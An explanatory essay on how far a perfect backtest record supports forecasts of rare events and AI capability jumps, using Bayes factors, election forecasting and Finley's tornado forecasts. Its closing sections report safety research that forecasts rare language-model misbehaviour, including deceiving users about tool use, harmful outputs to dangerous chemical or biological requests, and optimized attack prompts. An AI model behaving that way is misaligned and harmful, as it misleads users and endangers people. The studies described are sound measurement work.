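# How Much a Perfect Backtest Should Count When Forecasting Rare Events and AI Capability Jumps

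## What is a backtest, and what is it asked to show about AI?

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past cases whose outcomes are already known. An analyst gives the method only the information that existed at some earlier date, then compares its forecast with what happened. Traders backtest a strategy before they put money into it. Bank regulators require large banks to backtest their models of how much they could lose in a day. Meteorologists and oceanographers run their simulations over past weather and ocean conditions, which they call hindcasting. Backtesting is attractive because it is fast. A forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030, while a backtest over 2015 to 2025 may take an afternoon.

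Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) need that speed more than most, because few of their forecasts can yet be checked against outcomes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) lists the forms that forecasts of advanced AI now take: probabilities from experts, extrapolated test scores, trends in computing power, and backtested models of what AI agents can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters who want to be believed therefore tend to cite how well their method would have predicted past cases, and sometimes the record looks perfect because the method would have got every one right. How much should such a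 record change someone's forecast of a rare event, such as a sudden gain in AI ability or the arrival of a dangerous ability?

### From fitting the past to forecasting the future

Suppose an analyst has the best score on some AI test for each year from 2016 to 2025 and wants to know whether a certain kind of curve predicts it.

The weakest check is to draw the curve through all ten scores and see how close it passes. This measures the curve's fit to in-sample data, meaning the data used to build it. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points even if the points are pure noise, so a close fit is poor evidence about 2026. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001), which lists 32 principles, warns against choosing a time-series model by its fit to the data used to build it.

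A held-out test is stricter. The analyst fits the curve to the first seven scores, hides those for 2023 to 2025, and then forecasts them. The hidden scores count as out-of-sample only if the analyst used them neither to build the curve nor to choose that kind of curve over others. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) call the last known data point the forecast origin and the period after it the horizon. This test has a single origin, so its result depends on one period of history.

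In a rolling test, the origin moves forward after each forecast. The analyst fits the curve to 2016–2019 and forecasts 2020, then adds the true 2020 score to the data and forecasts 2021, and so on through 2025. This gives six forecasts instead of three, but they are not fully separate experiments because each tested year becomes part of the data for the next forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that careless use of this design lets information about the future leak into the fitting.

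In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a rolling test of six methods for forecasting AI progress. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The best method, which starts from a model's release date, typically missed the leading models' scores by about eight percentage points.

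A live forecast is one that the forecaster records before anyone knows the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues went on to make several. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 AI agents would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, with a simple set-up, and 87% with the best set-ups available. Armstrong treats a real-time test as the ideal, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it the gold standard. They add that researchers often settle for a backtest because a live test can take months or years, which is too long for someone comparing current models.

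A rolling backtest looks much like a series of live forecasts, but the analyst chooses the curve, the test and the questions already knowing how 2020 to 2025 turned out. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade your answer, you can infer that the answer is yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Real question sets have the same flaw. In one set they examined, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already been resolved.

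The forecaster in those question sets is a language model, which researchers ask about past elections or wars. This creates a further problem, because the text used to train the model may describe the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, split a backtest score into skill, legitimate knowledge of recent events, and memorised outcomes. They prove that no number of backtest scores can separate the three without information from outside the backtest. They conclude that each backtest needs an outside reference, such as a known date at which the training data end, but not that backtests are worthless. Trend lines can have a similar problem, because the person who drew the line may already have known the outcomes.

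### What forecasters of AI measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to test successive AI models. MMLU, for instance, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that the language model GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020 and that several models had passed 86% by 2024. Forecasters plot such scores against release dates and extend the line. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the line soon reaches its limit, so some forecasters change the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, on which the leading models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, and extends the trend three years ahead. Another measure without this limit is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The *International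 AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) used a success rate of 80%. It put the horizon for software tasks at 30 minutes, doubling about every seven months, and extended the trend to tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's size, data or training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) to its prediction error or its task scores. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when neither data nor training time is the limit, the loss L of a model with N parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) follows

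L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant that they estimated from the data. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling takes off some 5%. For compute the exponent is about 0.05. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the compute of the largest training runs growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace the formula implies a fall in loss of roughly 8% a year. Some of the trends in Kaplan and colleagues hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is a remarkable regularity. It lets a developer train small, cheap models, fit the curve, and read off the loss of a large model before paying for it. But the loss is an average over ordinary text. Whether the large model will write working code or plan a cyberattack is a question about downstream tasks, meaning tasks on which researchers test a trained model, as distinct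 from the text prediction it was trained on, and it takes a second formula to get from the one to the other.

An emergent ability is one that is near chance level in smaller models but appears in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, with examples such as arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a different family of models, the rise came at 68 billion. Anyone who had seen only the smaller models would have forecast that scores would stay near zero. In AI forecasting, emergent abilities are therefore mainly a worry, because the next model may do something that no trend in earlier models showed. *Agentic Large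 Language Models* (2026) describes the standing objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023, that all-or-nothing scoring may create the sharp rise, since smoother measures of the same models improve gradually.

A capability jump is a rise in measured ability much larger than the earlier trend implied for the same time or scale. A jump can occur without a larger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Forecasters may try to predict jumps directly, as yes-or-no events. Jumps also make other forecasts fail, because extending a trend assumes continuity and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The definition doesn't specify how much larger the rise must be, and an analyst who sets that threshold before looking at the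 scores is running a different test from one who sets it afterwards.

### How a record changes a belief

The tool for weighing a backtest is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It works on odds. A probability of one in five, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

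where the prior odds describe a belief before the evidence and the posterior odds the same belief after it. For a forecasting record,

Bayes factor = P(record if the method has skill) / P(record if it has none).

Suppose someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, then sees evidence that is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio of eight is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the odds by it gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two in three. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a Bayes factor of 1 and should change nothing, however impressive it looks. A perfect backtest record therefore establishes little by itself, because the Bayes factor also depends on how easily a worthless method could have produced the same record.

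The two hypotheses to compare are that the method has skill and that it has none. A method has skill if it captures information relevant to the outcomes, so that it would keep beating a forecaster who lacked that information. A method without skill can still have a perfect record through luck, or because someone searched through many candidate rules or adjusted the method after the outcomes were known.

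Measuring a method's skill also requires a benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. On a random walk, a series whose every step is unpredictable, no method can beat it except by chance. It can also be hard to beat on real data. Armstrong reports a 1984 study in which Schnaars forecast 98 yearly series of consumer-product sales up to five years ahead. The naive forecast was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods.

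Suppose a rule answers yes-or-no questions about capability jumps, such as "Will the next generation of models beat the trend on this benchmark by more than a set margin?" Tested on five past questions, it gets all five right. An unskilled rule would be right half the time, and a skilled one 90% of the time. Before seeing the record, the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is skilled, or odds of 1 to 9. How likely should the reader think it is after seeing the record? The example favors the rule by assuming that the five questions are independent and that nobody chose the rule because of its record or adjusted it after seeing the answers.

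### Two claims about AI

Forecasts of AI seldom come with such tidy numbers, but two common claims rely on a backtest in the same way. One is that scaling laws can predict new abilities. Its supporters fit a curve to small models and check it against larger ones that already exist. If the check succeeds, they ask others to trust the curve's forecast for a model that nobody has built. Wei and colleagues argued that emergent abilities, by their nature, cannot be predicted by this kind of extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that researchers disagreed about how unpredictable the jumps in ability are, and could not yet tell whether newer prediction methods would help.

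The other claim is that benchmark trends can predict when AI will gain dangerous abilities. Such predictions would be useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tied extra safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues extrapolated the time-horizon trend and estimated that AI agents could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration persisted. They thought AI might begin to automate AI research at that point. Both estimates use the same series of measurements but assume different growth rates. A backtest can check whether either rate would have matched the task lengths of earlier years, but no past score in the series tests the separate assumption that AI able to do week-long tasks might begin to automate research.

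## How much can a short perfect record prove when the test is fair?

The reader who gave the rule a 10% chance of being skilled should raise that to about 68% after seeing it answer five questions out of five. A rule that is right 90% of the time has a 0.9^5 chance of getting five independent questions right, or 59%. For a rule that is right half the time, the chance is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two:

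(0.9 / 0.5)^5 = 1.8^5 ≈ 19.

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 19 gives 19 to 9, or about a 68% chance that the rule has skill. There is still about one chance in three that it was guessing and got lucky. The forecast for a sixth question changes less than the opinion of the rule does. A skilled rule would get it right 90% of the time and a worthless one 50%, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 77%, up from 54% before the backtest.

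The 10% and the 50% are both assumptions, not results of the backtest. Someone who has watched many such rules fail might reasonably start at 1% instead of 10%. The 50% is the accuracy assumed under the rival explanation, and it is too low if the questions were easy. If anyone who followed the AI news could have answered 80% of them correctly, a perfect record is only (0.9/0.8)^5, or about 1.8, times as likely from a skilled rule as from such a person. The table shows the probability that the rule is skilled after five correct answers, for three priors and three rivals.

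| Prior belief in skill | Rival right 50% of the time | Rival right 70% | Rival right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 28% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% | 64% |

The rival's accuracy can go higher still when the questions concern events that almost never occur, since it can answer no every time.

The 90% is also a guess, though it matters less. A reader with no idea how accurate a skilled rule would be might spread belief evenly over everything from 50% to 100%. The Bayes factor then falls from 19 to 10.5, and the 10% rises to 54% instead of 68%. If a skilled rule never errs, the factor is 2^5, or 32, which is the most that five yes-or-no questions can give against a coin-flipper, and the 10% rises to 78%. A longer record helps less when the rival is good. If the skilled rule is again assumed to be right 90% of the time, raising the belief from 10% to 95% takes nine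 straight correct answers against a rival that is right half the time, and 44 against one that is right 80% of the time.

### The accuracy that a perfect record establishes

Some people would rather not state a prior at all. They can ask instead how inaccurate the rule could be and still have had a reasonable chance of a perfect record. If its accuracy is p and the questions are independent, the chance of n correct answers in n tries is p^n. Statisticians usually take 5% as the cut-off for a reasonable chance, so the lowest accuracy still in contention is the one that solves p^n = 0.05:

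p = 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rule's accuracy, which is 55% for five out of five, 74% for ten out of ten, and 86% for twenty out of twenty. A rule that is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, would therefore get all five right about one time in twenty. The bound does not mean that the rule has a 95% probability of being more than 55% accurate, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

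Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the corresponding formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The upper limit on the side effect's true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so five unharmed patients are compatible with a rate of 45%. They warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence, but show that a short clean record can support a more modest claim. The cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none of them loses any hearing, a doctor can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

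A claim of high accuracy needs far more cases. A forecaster needs 59 straight successes to put the lower bound at 95% (58 leave it just short) and 299 to put it at 99%. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they simulate a reactor accident many times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst result as their safety limit. With 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that the limit covers 95% of possible results (Hallee, 2019, *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*). Engineers who use the second-worst result instead need 93 runs, and those who use the third-worst need 124. Similarly, a forecaster with one miss needs 93 forecasts instead of 59 to support a claim of 95% accuracy, and one with two misses needs 124.

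### One election every four years

This problem is acute for forecasters of US presidential elections, who get one new result every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long a skilled forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. The calculation favors the forecaster by assuming that skill never changes, that each election is independent of the last, and that the pundit knows nothing the forecaster knows.

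They took 75% as a realistic level of skill, since the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had picked the winner in three of the previous four elections. After one election, such a forecaster is ahead of the pundit with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, behind with probability 12.5%, and otherwise level. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs only six elections, but one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

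These figures measure something slightly different from the calculation for the rule, because the pundit's luck varies as well as the forecaster's, but the two calculations agree well. Against a coin-flipper, each correct call by a 75%-accurate forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each miss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A typical run of 24 elections has 18 hits and 6 misses, which gives a Bayes factor of about 23. So a century of presidential elections would provide about as much evidence of skill as the rule's five perfect answers did. Five answers are enough for the rule because the example assumed that a skilled rule is right 90% of the time.

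Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined an endlessly repeated election in which the favorite's true chance of winning is 89%, the figure in FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecast for Joe Biden. An "oracle" always forecasts 89% and a competitor always forecasts 85%. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The oracle's penalty is slightly smaller than the competitor's when the favorite wins (0.11² against 0.15²), but larger by a wider margin when the favorite loses (0.89² against 0.85²). As a result, the oracle has the better score only while the favorite's observed win rate is above 87%, just two points below the true rate. The chance that the oracle has the better score takes 2,588 years to reach 95%.

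Election forecasts show how unstable such comparisons are. Some forecasters rely on polls, others on "fundamentals" such as economic growth and the standing of the party in power. The poll-based forecasts came closer to the final vote shares in 2008 and 2012, and the average fundamentals-based forecast came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, Grimmer and colleagues found nearly equal average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. The 2024 election added little to the record of wins and losses. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) recounts that FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, ended that campaign with a 50–50 forecast. Such a forecast may be sound, but its Bayes factor against a coin-flipper is 1 whoever wins.

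### Fifty results from one night

Every presidential election also produces a result in each of 50 states and the District of Columbia, and this looks like a way to collect evidence faster. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula that shows why it helps less than one would hope. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections. Write σ² for the variance of a single call, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and ρ for the correlation between any two scores in the same election. Scores from different elections are independent. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

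Var = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T.

The first term comes from luck specific to each state, and calling more states shrinks it. The second comes from luck that the states share, such as a nationwide polling error. N does not appear in the second term, so only more elections can reduce it. The formula also understates the difficulty because it treats all states as equally hard to call.

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases at hand. With n independent cases the variance would be σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

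n = N × T / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Suppose an analyst backtests a forecasting method on 50 AI benchmarks, using the scores of a single new generation of models. The forecast errors are likely to be correlated, since a generation that is better than expected at mathematics will often be better than expected at programming too. If the correlation, ρ, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 50/25.5, or 1.96, so the 50 scores provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding another 950 benchmarks would raise the effective sample size only to 1.998, because for one generation it can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Testing a second generation on the original 50 benchmarks would double the effective sample size. If the correlation were 0.1, the 50 scores from one generation would count as eight or nine.

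For a perfect record the difference is drastic. Fifty independent successes put the lower bound on accuracy at 94%. Two put it at 22%, which is worse than a coin. (The conversion is rough, since effective sample size matches the variance of the correlated scores and not their whole distribution.)

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) had made the same point about backtests in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. A model tested on ten past elections in fifty states has fewer than 500 independent data points. They were similarly cautious about a check that FiveThirtyEight published on hundreds of thousands of its own forecasts, because these covered every state on every available date but came from only a few election years. Even ten fully independent events provide little evidence. If a forecaster gives each a 70% chance, five to nine of them can happen without giving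 much reason to doubt the 70%.

### Margins and state results

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on *The Economist*'s election forecasts, nevertheless thought Grimmer and colleagues had overstated their case. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he accepted that the sample is small but objected to counting only who won, because forecasters also predict the margin. Models that used only fundamentals correctly predicted the elections of 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, none of which was close, and it would be absurd to treat those as coin flips. A forecast that Ronald Reagan would take about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984 could have been wrong in many ways even if he won, so it was a stricter test than a forecast that he would win. The same problem limits any record made up of winners alone, such as that of Allan Lichtman's election keys, because landslides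 are easy to predict and predicting near-ties correctly is mostly luck.

Medical researchers know well that such yes-or-no scoring loses information. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "low" at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data.

In the 2020 election, vote margins gave evidence of a forecasting bias that the record of wins and losses concealed. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) compared FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts with the results. The site called 53 of 56 contests correctly (Maine and Nebraska award some electoral votes by district), but it underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote in 47 of 51 places, by an average of 1.9 percentage points over all 51. Most states were too lopsided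 for an error of that size to change the winner. To allow for correlation between states, the analysis doubled the standard deviation that independent states would have had, which is equivalent to counting the 51 results as about 13. This reduced the evidence of bias from nearly five standard deviations to 2.4, which would still arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the forecasts were sound.

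Other forecasters sided with Gelman. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, pointed out that a coin-flipper doesn't even know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic. He proposed replacing the coin-flipper with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, and scoring forecasts by vote share. The economist Rajiv Sethi expected a coin-flipper to lose a great deal of money on a betting market. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) later tested three statistical models on the 2024 elections by calculating how much a trader who believed each model would have earned on such a market. The test covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. No model beat the market on the main contract, but some beat it convincingly on less prominent races. This test provides more information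 than one win or loss, but all 41 outcomes came from the same election, so a shared polling error could have moved many of them together.

Someone who flips a coin for each of 56 contests gets 53 or more right less than once in a trillion attempts. The correlation between states that Grimmer and colleagues point to doesn't change those odds, because the flips are independent of one another and of the results. Gelman wrote that "doing better than coin flipping is not hard."

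The argument is much stronger against Morris's smarter pundit. Repeating the winners of 2016 would have given 50 correct calls out of 56 in 2020, only three fewer than FiveThirtyEight. The two sets of calls differed in nine places that Trump had carried in 2016 and FiveThirtyEight expected Biden to win. Biden won six of them. A slightly larger polling error across the country could have made FiveThirtyEight wrong about several of those six at once, so they are poor evidence that its method is better in general.

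The same algebra applies to errors in vote share, so the 51 state margins of 2020 are good evidence of a bias in that year but weak evidence about the next election. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and measured how many it took for that model's own forecast to stand out from its competitors. It took between 14 and 22 elections when forecasts were scored on each state's win probability. When they were scored on the average error in electoral votes, which is a kind of margin, it took 39 elections to separate the forecast from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 version and more than 1,000 to separate it from *The Economist*'s. Gelman agreed that accuracy alone will practically never show which of several reasonable forecasts is best.

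An analyst who tests the rule about capability jumps discards information in the same way, by recording that a generation of models beat the trend but not by how much. Forecasting the size of each rise would make the same test more informative, but the analyst would still have only five generations to learn from.

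## Why does a record from quiet years say little about rare jumps?

When an event almost never happens, a forecaster can build a nearly perfect record by always saying that it won't. The classic case dates from 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, he had forecast twice a day whether conditions favored a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

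| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

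Yet Finley did have skill. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, while the base rate was only 1.8%. He warned before 28 of the 51 tornadoes but on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so a warning had a Bayes factor of 21 in favor of a tornado. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this because it counts an easy "no tornado" the same as a successful warning, and 2,680 of Finley's 2,708 correct forecasts were "no tornado."

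Within six months, three critics had proposed other scores. Gilbert left out the correct forecasts of no tornado. He took Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, subtracted from each the 1.8 hits that 100 random warnings would have produced, and divided the first result by the second to get 0.216. The logician C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which Finley had warned (72/2,752) from the share of tornadoes he had warned of (28/51), which gives 0.523. Peirce interpreted this as the fraction of forecasts that would have to come from an infallible forecaster, with the rest being random guesses, to produce Finley's table. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle multiplied the share of warnings that succeeded by the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of, also with a correction for chance, and got 0.142.

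Someone who never forecasts a tornado rightly scores zero on both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures. But the measures treat false alarms very differently. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather-research centre, notes that when events are rare, Peirce's score approaches the share of events that the forecaster predicted. If Finley had issued 100 more false alarms, Peirce's score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.49, while Gilbert's would have halved. The choice between them depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Neither can measure skill at predicting tornadoes if no tornado occurs.

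### Ten years without a jump

A forecaster of capability jumps may have a record that contains no jumps. Suppose that ten years pass without a jump of some specified size, and that each year had the same chance of producing one, independent of the other years. Carter and Woolson derived a formula for side effects that no patient has suffered. Applied here, it gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of a jump of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

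A quiet decade does rule out very frequent jumps, since if the chance of a jump were 50% each year, fewer than one decade in a thousand would be quiet. But it is still compatible with a jump about every four years. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend 3/n as the upper bound on a complication's rate after n operations without it, provided that n is above 30. By this rule, lowering the bound on jumps to 2% a year would take about 150 quiet years.

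Counting in months instead of years doesn't lower the bound. After 120 quiet months, the bound is 2.5% a month, which compounds to the same 26% a year.

Using the bound as a forecast would be a mistake. Someone who planned on a rate of 26% would expect two or three jumps per decade, right after a decade with none. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations.

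A best estimate needs a prior, and after ten quiet years the estimate depends heavily on which prior is used. A prior that treats all yearly rates as equally likely gives an 8.3% chance of a jump next year. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice when assuming little, gives 4.5%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend building what is known about the event into the prior.

Suppose one forecaster gave a jump a 2% chance every year, another gave it 10%, and ten years passed without one. Asked for a yes or no, both would have answered no each year, so both have a perfect record of ten out of ten. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.98^10, or 82%, if the first forecaster is right and 0.90^10, or 35%, if the second is. The Bayes factor is therefore only 2.3 in favor of the first. A reader who initially thought each forecaster equally likely to be right would have put the yearly chance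 of a jump at 6%, and should now lower it to 4.4%.

If a jump comes in the eleventh year, it favors the second forecaster by a factor of 0.10/0.02, or 5, which more than offsets the evidence from the ten quiet years. It takes 19 quiet years to offset one jump. These figures also assume a constant yearly rate, although developers now train models with far more compute than they did ten years ago.

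### Scoring probabilities, and scoring all of them

Yes-or-no scoring can't separate these two forecasters, so an evaluator has to score their probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A penalty equal to the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a jump, 0 for none) is not proper. Someone who believes 10% and states q expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q, or 0.1 + 0.8q, and so does best by stating zero. The Brier score squares the gap, which makes 10% the best answer. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them.

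A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the evaluator applies it to the quiet years too. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe how forecasters who always predict disaster look best when people judge forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people (the scientists later won their appeal). If we counted only the tornadoes that occurred in 1884, someone who forecast a tornado on every occasion would have looked better than Finley, with all 51 predicted correctly to his 28.

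Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that forecasters could know in advance and a more variable part that nobody could. The best possible forecaster predicted the knowable part. An "extremist" added 2.5 to that prediction every time. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the best forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was 1.16, against 1.35 for the best forecaster. Most of those outcomes were high because the unpredictable part was large, so even the best forecast was too low. When outcomes are highly predictable, the extremist no longer does better on the highest ones.

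An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting cases according to the forecast, for example by checking how many of Finley's 100 warnings came true. Proper scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes also avoid it, and they rank the extremist last again. But these scores don't add evidence. In several of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the plain logarithmic score identified the better forecaster at least as well.

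The same issue arises in a recent paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an older model, then counted the misbehavior. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the measurements from the released model. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On a proper score covering all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat this baseline (p = 0.66).

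The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasizes the categories with large changes because they matter most, which is reasonable. But selecting categories because they changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to select the categories in which the simulation had forecast a large change.

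### Rare among many queries, or rare in one history

A misbehavior that occurs once in 100,000 messages still happens thousands of times a day, because users send language models billions of messages daily. A developer who wants a better estimate of its rate can examine more messages. A capability jump is rare in a different sense, because it is rare within a single history, and nobody can rerun that history to better estimate how often jumps occur.

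Large samples have limits too. OpenAI reports that its simulation could not measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. To estimate how often rarer behaviors occur, a developer has to extrapolate from cases in which the model came close to misbehaving.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test query they measure p, the probability that the model responds with a specified harmful output. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has some such probability. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

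log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to rarer queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the chance has risen from 10^-8 to 10^-4, which halves the exponent. Along the line, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 has a 1% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 10% chance. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

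To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the true value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. These are useful results for forecasts up to several hundred times beyond the data. But both sets of queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ.

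How well a record predicts rare events depends on where its cases came from. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict the worst case among unseen queries, but those queries came from a random split of one pool of reworded requests, so they were much like the queries used to make the prediction. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that the probability of a rare behavior has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution of prompts. Their own estimates varied substantially between distributions.

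Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line method on real user prompts marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models. They note that the method can fail if the line bends beyond the data or if the test set lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. They built an example of the second problem in which 0.32% of prompts were optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, so a line drawn from it fit only the ordinary prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three attacks.

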